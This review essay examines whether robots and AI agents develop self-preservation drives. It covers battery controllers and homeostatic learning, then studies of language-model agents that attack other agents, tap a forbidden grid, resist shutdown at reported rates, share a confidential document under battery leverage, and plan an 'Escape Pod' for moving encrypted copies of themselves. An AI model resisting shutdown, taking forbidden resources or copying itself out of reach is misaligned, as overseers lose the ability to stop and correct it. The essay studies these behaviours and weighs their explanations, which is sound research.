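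The STRANDS robots also recorded how long each stretch of a route took and how often they failed to get through, then planned routes that avoided the slow or unreliable ones. This helped them stay in service, but the planner was designed to find quick, reliable routes to the next task. This is limited evidence that a robot can learn over weeks to avoid trouble without acquiring a motive that persists after its tasks end.

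One of the seven runs in 2015 ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The researchers were measuring how long the run lasted, but they had not trained the robot to maximise its lifetime. If they had, the decorator would have been an obstacle to that objective.

The same problem could arise with a broader measure. In *Robots That Last*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose scoring long-running robots on their useful service, minus penalties for human intervention, downtime, repeated failures and wear. This is a sensible way to judge a robot, but training one to maximise the total could give it a reason to avoid helpers and off switches. The researchers prefer a scorecard to a single number and list safety stops as a separate cause of downtime, so a designer could avoid penalising a robot for stops it was ordered to make.

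Other trials show how much human help a long deployment can involve. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking robot that spent 49 days at a research facility, but only 13 hours of that carrying out missions. People intervened 25 times. Twelve interventions were minor, but four required restarting all the robot's software or rebooting an onboard computer. The longest period without a serious problem was 14 days. One bug appeared only after heat had built up and slowed the processor, so a short trial might have missed it.

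*Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that patrolled one floor during office hours in a 16-day trial. It spent 69% of the available time patrolling, and its supervisors had to step in four times when it had not asked for help.

The CoBots mentioned earlier have no arms, so they were designed to ask passers-by to press lift buttons or put things in their baskets, according to *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019). They also could not charge themselves. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* calls this reliance on human help "symbiotic autonomy". It keeps a robot useful for years, but it also makes the robot easy to stop, because people can just stop helping.

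### Humanoids that change their own batteries

The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours on a charge (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). In July 2025, the company announced that its Walker S2 could change its own battery in three minutes without powering down (EyeShenzhen, *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down*, 2025). The robot has two batteries and can work on one.

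Other companies followed. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that its new Atlas walks to a station when its charge is low, changes its batteries and goes back to work. *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) describes another humanoid that changes its own batteries. UBTECH's Walker S3, launched on 29 November 2026, works eight-hour shifts and changes batteries in 30 seconds (Faisal, 2026, *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*).

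UBTECH says the Walker S2 chooses whether to swap or recharge its battery based on the priority of its tasks. This is close to a maintenance subgoal, because the robot's work determines how it maintains its battery.

These robots no longer need a person to plug them in, but they do need a working station with charged batteries. People still have to maintain the station and replace worn-out batteries. The Walker S3's batteries are rated for 3,000 charge cycles, which a battery that ran flat three times a day would use up in less than three years.

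The humanoids also have less of a field record than the service robots. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, reports that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and concept testing. An engineer remotely piloted Atlas at its first public demonstration in January 2026, and Boston Dynamics plans for it to help build cars at a Hyundai plant by 2028 (WBUR, 2026). He et al. argue that even the claim that a robot "ran for 24 hours" is incomplete without a record of when people rescued it and why it stopped. Fast battery changes are little evidence of when a robot will need rescue or why it will stop.

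### A delivery robot that runs away

None of these robots had a routine for keeping people away. *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes one for a delivery robot that might face vandals, thieves or children who harass it. The routine is based on animal defenses. The robot might flee, zigzag, hide, or drop its parcel as a lizard sheds its tail. It might also play dead by shutting down for a while, so being off could itself protect it.

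In simulation, a robot responded to an attacking drone by fleeing, zigzagging or hiding. It calculated a risk score from the drone's distance, sound and speed, and from the robot's own battery level. Different scores triggered different responses, all at twice the robot's normal speed. A controller that only had to keep the battery charged would not need the drone measurements or the escape rules.

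Adding self-preservation often did more harm than good. Against a drone that never stopped chasing it, the robot made 138 of 150 deliveries with no self-preservation. It made the same number when it could only flee, although fleeing usually left it farther from the drone. With all three responses, it made 116 deliveries, and the drone caught it 32 times instead of 11. Hiding sometimes took the robot towards the drone, and it could get stuck switching between its refuge and its destination as the risk score rose and fell.

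In this case, the designers had to add resistance to attackers separately from energy management. The experiment does not show that resistance always needs its own rules, because a more capable planner might work out that running away would protect its deliveries.

It also shows a risk of building in such rules. The risk score had no term for who was approaching. If engineers used the same method to detect people, the robot could mistake a technician coming to press the stop button for a thief. Chiu and colleagues mention nearness to "good users" as something a designer could measure, but did not include it in the test.

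### Is a limit that always wins a drive?

There is a good case for calling the battery limit a drive, and it clearly is one in Omohundro's weak sense of the word. It applies whatever the robot's task is, and it always takes priority over that task. If the robot has no task, û is zero, but the controller still sends the robot to charge when its battery margin runs low. Few animals put food so strictly before everything else. Notomista and Egerstedt describe survivability as the ability "to remain alive (in a robotic sense)".

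The reserve limit is arguably not a self-maintenance drive, because it protects only the battery's charge, and only by sending the robot to a charger. It gives the robot no reason to collect spare batteries or find a safer place to work. If someone unplugs the charger but the controller's map still shows it as working, the controller will send the robot there anyway, whereas the lawnmower with a self-maintenance drive looked for power elsewhere. The formula also gives the robot no reason to stop an engineer from lowering the reserve from 10% to 5%.

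The second answer better fits the test used for the Mars rovers, which was to look at what a machine does when its usual methods fail. Either way, engineers wrote the limit into the controller, so physical operation did not force it on the robot.

The limit also doesn't imply that the robot will resist being switched off. The formula has a term for the battery's energy but none for an operator cutting the power. If an operator switches the robot off at 80% charge, the battery is still well above the reserve, so the limit doesn't make the controller guard the switch beforehand, and the controller can't act once the power is off.

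The result is different if the operator stops the robot by telling the task program to stand still. That only sets û to zero, and the battery limit overrides û. In the worked example, a robot told to wait 25 metres from its charger would start moving towards it as soon as its charge fell below 80%. This would count as shutdown resistance, even though the robot had no motive to stay on. To prevent it, the stop command must override the battery limit as well as the task, which may leave the robot with a flat battery.

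## Experiments on machines with built-in bodily needs

A battery limit restricts what a robot may do, but its objective is still its task. Some researchers have instead made the condition of the machine's body all or part of its objective. Their experiments show what a machine does once it has a bodily need, but less about where such needs come from, because in most of them a designer supplied the need.

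W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built an early machine of this kind, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. It had four linked units, each with a needle that currents from the other units could push to either side. If a needle moved outside the limits Ashby had chosen, a switch rewired its unit at random, again and again until the machine found wiring that kept the needles within them.

At about the same time, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots called tortoises. They drove towards moderate light and turned away from bright light, including the lamp in the hutch where they could recharge. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its light-sensing circuit became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer repelled it and it drove into the hutch. This change in sensitivity was enough to produce behaviour that an observer might call hunger.

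*Basic Cycles, Utility and Opportunism in Self-Sufficient Robots* (1997), by David McFarland and Emmet Spier, studies robots that must find their own fuel and also do useful work. Such a robot repeats a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. If it works for too long, it may run out of fuel before it finds more, and if it refuels too often, it gets little done. Self-maintenance is a subgoal for a robot that refuels only to get back to work. The later experiments remove the work or make it secondary, and reward the machine for maintaining itself.

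### Rewarding a machine for meeting its needs

The most widely used recipe comes from a theory of animal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from set points, the ideal values of bodily variables such as temperature or blood sugar. An animal's drive is the distance between its current state and its set points, and its reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces that distance:

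D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here hᵢ is the current value of one variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m set how steeply drive grows with distance. In the simplest case there is one variable, and n and m are both 1. If a robot's charge has a set point of 100 and rises from 60 to 75, the distance falls from 40 to 25, so the robot receives a reward of 15. If the charge later drains back to 60, the robot receives a reward of −15.

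In that version, 15 units of charge give the same reward however empty the battery is. Keramati and Gutkin choose n greater than m, and both greater than 1, to match how animals behave. With n = 4 and m = 2, charging from 60 to 75 gives a reward of 975, but charging from 75 to 90 gives only 525. The reward for charging from 60 to 75 falls to about 545 if the robot's temperature is also 40 units from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin compare this drop with the way hunger reduces an animal's interest in sex.

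They prove that maximising this reward over time is the same as minimising deviations from the set points, provided that later rewards and deviations are discounted, meaning they count for less than earlier ones. Without discounting, a robot whose battery drains from 60 to 5 before charging to 75 loses 55 and then gains 70, for the same total of 15 as a robot that charges straight away. Discounting gives the early loss more weight, so the robot has a reason not to let its charge fall dangerously low first.

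The evidence comes from simulations. In one, an agent started 30 units from its set point, without knowing which actions were good, and moved one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each followed for 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents learned to avoid extremes they had never reached, because smaller deviations had already reduced their reward. In another simulation, agents learned to warm themselves when a cue signaled that their temperature was about to drop.

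Avoiding extremes and acting on a warning both emerged from learning. Keramati and Gutkin supplied the set points and the reward.

This reward can favor a robot being switched off over staying on. Suppose the robot's only objective is to stay near its set point, and someone switches it off at full charge. If the battery holds its charge, the distance from the set point stays at zero, which is the best possible result. If the robot stays on, it will drain and recharge, and because each loss comes before the gain that makes up for it, the discounted total is negative, which is worse than being switched off. At a charge of 60, the robot would have a reason to delay the stop, but only until it had recharged.

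Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out a related weakness in the original theory. In that theory, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that has reached its set point can stay in a perfect state by doing nothing. They added a simulated body that drifts even when the agent is idle, along with fatigue that forces it to rest. The agent had to discover how this body responded to its actions, and it learned behavior that helped it survive. A real battery provides some of that drift without simulation, but how fast it drains while the robot is off depends on the hardware.

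### The robot that overheated while charging

*Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) describes a small wheeled robot with two needs that could conflict. The robot drove around a 224 by 108 centimetre arena lit by coloured lamps. Its movements were real, but the researchers simulated its charge and temperature so that they would not lose data when a battery died.

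Their controller, CogSis, simulates a flock moving between two points of attraction, one for charge and one for temperature. The strength of each point's pull changes with the matching reading, and the flock's position determines which need the robot acts on. A small memory then supplies the colour of light associated with that need, and the robot drives towards or away from the light. The researchers compared CogSis with a simpler controller that used fixed thresholds instead of the flock.

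In the first experiment, the robot recharged under a blue lamp, and its task was to warm itself under a red lamp on the other side of the arena. It could not finish warming up before it had to leave and recharge. Each controller had six runs, and the researchers stopped any run that reached 29 minutes. With one controller, four runs reached the limit and the other two lasted 2.5 and 6 minutes. With the other controller, no run lasted longer than 10 minutes. The longer runs were CogSis's according to the paper's text and statistics, but the other controller's according to the headings in its results table.

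The second experiment gave a clearer result. A single lamp now both charged and heated the robot, so the robot failed if it stayed away too long or stayed under the lamp too long. CogSis failed in 1 of 13 runs, and the threshold controller failed in 6 of 13. The researchers had chosen the charging and heating rates to make the problem hard but solvable, after both controllers had failed within 2.5 minutes under earlier settings.

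This is good evidence that one way of balancing needs can work better than another, at least in a small arena. It does not show that having needs made the robot last longer, because the threshold robot had the same needs.

Stovold and colleagues gave the robot its needs, the danger levels, and the routines for approaching and avoiding light, so it learned less than its behaviour might suggest. In a separate training phase, it learned to associate blue light with charging and red light with heat, and stored these associations in a grid of six ones and zeros. The team turned learning off for the survival tests.

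### Movement as a by-product of hunger

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) found that, in simulation, rewards based on the change in drive worked best, and that adaptive behaviour could emerge from low-level control of a body's motors. A later review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), explains the process. A hungry agent can't restore its energy by an internal adjustment and has to reach food, so it learns to move its whole body even though it isn't rewarded for moving.

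The review also says that an agent may let one variable worsen temporarily if this reduces the total deviation later, much as a fever helps a body fight an infection. It cites a 2024 study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that the method can work in real-world systems, but gives no figures for how long a robot kept itself running.

*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated robots that needed energy and used it at one of three rates. Some learned only from meeting this need, while others also received a fixed amount of a second reward, called pleasure, at each charging spot. Pleasure had the largest effect on the behaviour of robots that used energy slowly. When survival was at risk, the robots ignored pleasure.

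The table separates what the designers of these machines supplied from what the machines worked out.

| Machine | Supplied | Worked out by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | Limits for the needles | Wiring that kept the needles within them |
| CogSis robot | Needs, danger levels, routines for approaching and avoiding light | Which colour meant charging and which meant heat |
| Agents of Keramati and Gutkin | Set points and the reward for approaching them | Avoiding extremes, warming up in advance |
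| Agents of Berto and colleagues | An energy need, pleasure at each charging spot | Where to go, and when to ignore pleasure |

Designers can give robots needs unrelated to survival. Berto and colleagues review earlier robots whose drives included social contact and stimulation. These drives helped regulate how the robots interacted with people. A set point for the time since the last conversation uses the same mathematics as one for the battery.

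### Proposals for vulnerable robots

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose making robots vulnerable. They suggest soft bodies full of sensors, so that a robot can detect threats to its own condition and use that information to guide its behaviour. As Laurencon and colleagues summarise it, such robots would have something like emotions, tied directly to their internal states. They would learn from their surroundings, without designers preparing them for every situation.

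Man and Damasio propose building self-preservation into intelligent machines as the overarching goal. This is easier to defend than the claim that having a body makes such a drive inevitable. A soft body alone would not provide the goal, because a robot can sense a tear in its skin without doing anything about it.

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, object that designers of curious machines usually write the curiosity in by hand, for example by rewarding novelty. They propose a "mortal agent" that has a network with memory and homeostasis as its only goal. They expect it to develop curiosity and an internal model of the world as it learns to survive, but they have not yet tested this. A successful test would explain how curiosity can develop from a survival motive, but the designers would still have supplied that motive.

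The more recent *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also builds in bodily needs. It proposes making a machine's estimates of its internal state its main source of reward and using them to control how it learns and acts.

### Agents that avoid death without a reward for survival

What designers supply and what emerges are hardest to separate under the maximum occupancy principle. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) gives its agents no set points and no reward for food or survival. The agents choose actions only to keep their future behaviour as varied as possible.

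The measure of variety is entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices over more options. The value of a state s is

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))]

H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ discounts future steps. In most of the experiments, β is zero, so only the action entropy counts.

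An agent that chooses evenly among nine moves scores ln 9, or about 2.2, per step. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so it scores ln 1, or zero, at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving freely forever gives a total of about 22, compared with zero for being dead. The agent therefore has a reason to eat, even though eating adds nothing directly to its score.

In one simulation, agents moved through four rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used one unit of energy. The occupancy agent stored energy and explored all four rooms, but when it ran low it went to the food with almost no variation. An agent with the same body, hunger and food that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the arena. The comparison shows that a physical need does not produce foraging by itself.

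In another simulation, the agent was a mouse that died if a cat caught it. It often led the cat around an obstacle and then doubled back to the unguarded food, circling clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for each step it stayed alive circled clockwise about 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot whose run ended if it fell learned to walk, jump and spin. When the researchers added hunger and distant food, it headed straight for the food and wandered only after it had eaten.

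Nobody programmed these strategies, and no term in the formula rewards being alive. The agents still have a self-maintenance drive by the definitions used so far, because they have no task and their only objective always gives them a reason to stay alive.

### Is survival hidden in the objective?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Entropy is never negative and death scores zero, so any future with some variety scores better than death. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, attributes this instinct to how the model divides the world into actions and states. Once a modeller specifies that a dead agent has only one action, an agent that values variety will avoid death.

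A robot with a flat battery can't do anything, so giving it only one option describes its state accurately. A defender can argue that nobody has therefore added a penalty for dying. But the loss of options affects the agent's behavior only because its objective rewards having them.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues analyse a variation in which changing the objective removes the agent's survival behaviour, although its body, its food and the danger of starving stay the same. Instead of total entropy, the agent maximises entropy relative to a baseline of choosing evenly among the available actions. With nine moves, an even choice scores ln 9 − ln 9 = 0. A dead agent also scores 0, because ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. Death therefore no longer lowers the agent's score, and the best policy is to wander at random whether or not there are deadly states nearby.

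So the survival motive was in the objective from the start, although it was less visible than in a formula with a set point. A designer who wanted a playful or curious robot might choose an objective that rewards future variety and unintentionally give the robot a motive to protect itself.

Survival is also still a means to an end for these agents, and they sometimes risk it. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the controls sometimes failed on one half of the track. Agents that also valued unpredictable outcomes (β above zero) spent more time on that half, which could shorten their lives considerably.

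*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the method to agents that can't see everything. The agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sites in opposite corners. They could hold up to 30 units of energy, used one unit per step, and regained 15 from food. An agent had to visit a site to find out whether it had food. The occupancy agent roamed widely when it had more than 15 units and headed for food when it had 15 or less.

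The researchers compared the occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the states they expect or prefer. They gave the active inference agent equal preferences for all states except zero energy, which they marked as undesirable. Both agents foraged. When the researchers set the active inference agent's randomness so that the two lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sites 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. With less randomness, the active inference agent lived longer but stayed close to one site.

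The survival motive was explicit in one agent and implicit in the other. Even for the occupancy agent, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to set the value of every state without energy to zero when they solved the equations. Agents with different objectives can therefore forage in similar ways, and an observer who saw only the robot going to its charger could not tell which objective it had.

### Starvation is not the same as a stop order

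None of these experiments tested whether a machine would let a person stop it. Stovold and colleagues ended the surviving runs at 29 minutes because their camera could not record any longer, and CogSis could not anticipate this. The simulated runs ended when the agent starved, fell over, got caught or reached the end of the programmed run.

Of everything in these experiments, the cat most resembles an operator, because it can end the mouse's activity from outside. The mouse learned to evade it. Nothing in the mouse's model distinguishes an attacker from a technician coming to switch the mouse off, and the same is true of the risk score of the delivery robot that fled from drones.

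The agent's reason to resist being switched off would depend largely on how the designer represented that state. If it is permanent and has only one available action, its value is zero, the same as starvation. If the agent expects someone to restart it after ten steps, and γ is 0.9, it keeps about 35% of the value of carrying on from the same state. It would then have less reason to resist, but still some.

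The set-point robot described earlier could behave quite differently, since at full charge it does better switched off. To compare the two, researchers could give each agent a model of an off switch that stops it without draining its battery, then have a person try to use the switch at different levels of charge. Resistance only at low charge would suggest that the agent resists so that it can recharge first. If it resisted just as much with a full battery, the cause would more likely be an objective that rewards it for staying active.

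## Experiments on language models that must manage energy

The machines in the previous section had bodily needs because their designers built them in. Nobody trains a language model to keep a battery charged, so a model that controls a body with limited energy is a better test of whether survival behaviour can appear without a built-in need.

### A grid world where agents can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square and 1 to stay put. Landing on a food source adds 50. An agent can share its energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero.

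At each step, the model receives a prompt (a text describing its situation) and replies with its next action. The prompts contain no instruction to survive, and most of the experiments set no goal. But the wording is far from neutral, since it includes the sentence "If your energy drops below zero, you die", a statement that agents can "attack and kill" others, and a request for the model's "thoughts and feelings" before it acts. In preliminary runs, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and saw similar behaviour.

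Where food was plentiful, copies of GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. This is surprising behavior for an agent with a drive to maintain itself, because the 150 units of energy it uses to reproduce could keep it alive for another 150 steps if it stood still.

Two harsher tests followed. In one, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food, so killing the other would roughly double an agent's remaining time. In the other, each agent had instructions to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe route. The rest had to cross poison, and their prompt included a warning that they would "die soon" if they stepped on it. The published percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six runs per condition, and the table converts the percentages on that basis.

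| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
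| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Four models complied in 33% of runs when poison was in the way, and three complied in 100%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, is weak evidence that the poison mattered, because it complied only half the time even on the safe route. The other three each complied in all six runs on the safe route but in only two with poison, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

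The evidence that calling it a game has an effect is weaker. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, but with six runs in each condition, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct that it doesn't act on when nothing real is at stake. It is at least as plausible that the added sentence led the model to treat the scenario as a different kind of story.

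The results in the table also don't fit well with a single, standing motive to stay alive, which should have led each model to protect itself in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half its runs, yet walked into the poison every time it was ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, but in five of six runs it gave some of its last energy to the other starving agent.

Refusing the poison may not have been disobedience. Agents run by the three models that always obeyed got 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they apparently died about halfway, without the treasure. An agent pursuing only the treasure would therefore have gained nothing by setting out. The experiment would be a better test of a drive to survive if the poison killed agents only after they had reached the treasure.

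### Simulations that ask for survival

Some researchers tell language models that they need energy to survive. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave groups of four agents the primary goal of surviving 13 turns, each of which used one unit of power. The agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which the prompt said supplied hospitals and homes. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. Other models tapped it repeatedly, up to 36 times in a simulation, including in versions where every agent started with enough power to last. The agents in those versions can't have been stealing power to survive, although an observer who saw only the theft might have assumed they were.

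In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli's *The Energy Society* (2026), five small models lost energy for every token (roughly, every fragment of a word) they generated, and regained it by answering exam questions. At zero they deactivated, and only a gift of energy from another agent could revive them. Survival was described in the prompt as their primary motivation. When the prompt also included an instruction to maximise the energy of the whole group, agents gave energy away to revive others, sometimes deactivating themselves in the process. They might have received a gift in return, so this was not quite self-sacrifice. Still, the survival motive in the prompt did not reliably outweigh the group goal.

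### The robot that could not dock

In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled a small wheeled robot, built on the base of a robot vacuum, to run errands around an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot through a web page completed 95%.

The episode relevant to survival happened by accident during development, when the charging dock malfunctioned as the battery was running down and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first the model responded sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out and the battery was at 19%, and recommending that a person check the dock and perhaps move the robot closer. By the time it was numbering its attempts in the twenties, it was producing pages of theatrical text, including a therapy session for the robot's "docking anxiety" and a musical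 with its own reviews.

The model's text grew wilder as identical failures piled up, but the reported battery level was 19% in both the first report and the musical. This makes fear of a flat battery a doubtful explanation. The model's suggested remedies included an emergency restart and a return to factory settings, which are strange choices for a system trying to preserve itself. Its one useful step towards survival, asking for human help, came before the text became dramatic.

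More basically, the model had been told to dock, so its attempts to reach the charger cannot show whether it was obeying or wanted to keep running. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the meltdown in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failure.

The incident prompted them to test whether a low battery would give people leverage over a model. They ran the battery down, led the model to believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for improper favours, such as a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, perhaps without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen, but told the user where the laptop was when he offered to come and close it.

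Neither response shows that the battery mattered. GPT-5's answer would have been natural from a robot with a full charge, and the same message included a plan to recharge at the dock, so the model may not have been treating the charger as broken. Sharrock and colleagues report no trial of the same requests with a full battery. Without one, the test shows that these models handled private information carelessly, but it provides little evidence of what they would do to stay on.

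### Paying to stay alive on the internet

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents over a longer period and with real operating costs. The agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, where they could write, post, run code and take payments. They had no assigned task. Each call to the underlying language model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget counted as dead.

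Masumori and colleagues wanted to see self-maintenance and set up their experiment to encourage it. The software they built on came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. In late April they removed that instruction and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that agents sent unprompted then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behavior from behavior encouraged by the new wording. The agents could also find out about the project they were part of.

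Even with this encouragement, none of the agents earned enough to keep running before the initial 600 dollars ran out, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. The first money an agent earned was 5 dollars, a third of one day's allowance, from a stranger who bought its book of essays. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

The agents earned little and spent time writing music, which a person who needed to pay rent might have done less. But their poor earnings don't prove that they were indifferent to survival, because phone verification and tests for human users kept them out of many services. Masumori and colleagues also found that the agents were much worse at working out what would keep them going than at solving problems somebody had set them, so they could have had a drive to survive but been bad at acting on it.

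The most drive-like behaviour came from the agents as a group. They devised a protocol called the Escape Pod, which allows an encrypted copy of an agent to move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host computer has died. The researchers saw no attempts to bypass containment or seize resources, though people monitored the agents and could halt any of them. The agents had been told that they were artificial life in a project about staying alive, which gave them strong cues to plan for their own rescue. OpenLife leaves open whether they would do so without those cues.

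### Newer models on robots with batteries

Language models have become far better at controlling robots since Butter-Bench. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone with a robot dog, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed less than a year before. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tests several models on bodies ranging from a robotic arm to a simulated humanoid, and *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) scores models on ten household and industrial jobs. These tests measure skill, but the improvement since Butter-Bench means that findings about the motives of 2025 models may already be out of date.

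In another 2026 study, *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to plan for a simulated farm robot. When the battery ran low partway through a round of plant scans, the model sent the robot to its shelter to charge, then resumed the round where it had stopped. This is a simple example of maintenance as a subgoal. Nobody had specified how full the battery should be, and the model stopped charging at 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs. A robot with a drive to preserve itself would presumably have charged fully every time.

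In the same study, a person pressed the emergency stop on a physical robot because its arm was about to hit a table. The model noticed that the arm no longer worked, waited until the person released the stop, and then accepted a change of plan. The model could do little else with the disabled arm, but it didn't look for a way around the stop.

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave language models a rule for a humanoid robot, which had to sit down and refuse to move until charged if its battery fell below 15%. The main trials used scripted commands and invented sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the rule reliably. GPT-4o-mini often kept moving when the operator ordered it to, without rechecking its battery. This accounted for 9 of its 19 safety violations in the sessions where it could see the full conversation.

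The humanoid that sits down at 14% battery and ignores its operator is following an instruction in its prompt, though to an observer it would look like the robot with the survival instinct. The robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini would have kept walking until its battery ran out.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear orders

None of these energy tests measured whether a model would block its own shutdown. In a separate test, Palisade Research's robot dog interfered with its shutdown. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it. The dog had a patrol to finish, and that goal alone is enough reason to interfere. In formal models of shutdown, a planner that values only completed work also interferes.

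Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour is due to the unfinished task and the wording of the instructions. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions, while Schlatter et al. found that clear instructions did not always stop other models from resisting.

Of thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown most often, in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Thorstad concludes from these figures that the problem lies largely with one model on one task, and that most of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

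That is fair as a judgement of how common the behaviour is, but it doesn't fully answer the other side's point that an operator may give a reasonable order and not be obeyed. Schlatter et al. also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it came in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain this well, since moving an instruction does not make it vaguer. A survival drive doesn't explain it any better, because its effect should not depend on where the instruction was written.

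### Imitation, task or drive

Imitation of human text explains the widest range of these results. Models learn from writing in which people, animals and fictional robots struggle to live, and a prompt about dying leads them to produce similar text. This would explain the docking musical, the unprompted reproduction, and why small changes in wording had large effects. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing.

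The drive to complete a task explains the farm robot's behaviour and probably most of the shutdown results. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes self-preserving behaviour in general to the pursuit of goals by systems that have tools and understand their situation. But this explanation does not easily account for GPT-4o's attacks on the grid, where the agent had no task to protect.

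A standing drive would explain those attacks, but it should also persist when the prompt is reworded, and GPT-4o's aggression mostly did not. The other two explanations could still be compatible with a drive. If a model learned a survival motive from novels and then acted on it whatever the task or the wording of the prompt, that motive would be a self-maintenance drive regardless of its origin. Imitation could also do harm in a robot, because a machine acting out a desperate character can still hit someone.

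Three changes to the experiments would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Change | If imitation | If task completion | If a standing drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "you die" with "the run ends" | Survival behaviour fades | Little change | Little change |
| Finish the task, or give it to another robot | Continues while the wording suggests danger | Stops | Continues |
| Let the robot complete its task by destroying itself | Depends on the story the prompt suggests | It goes ahead | It holds back |

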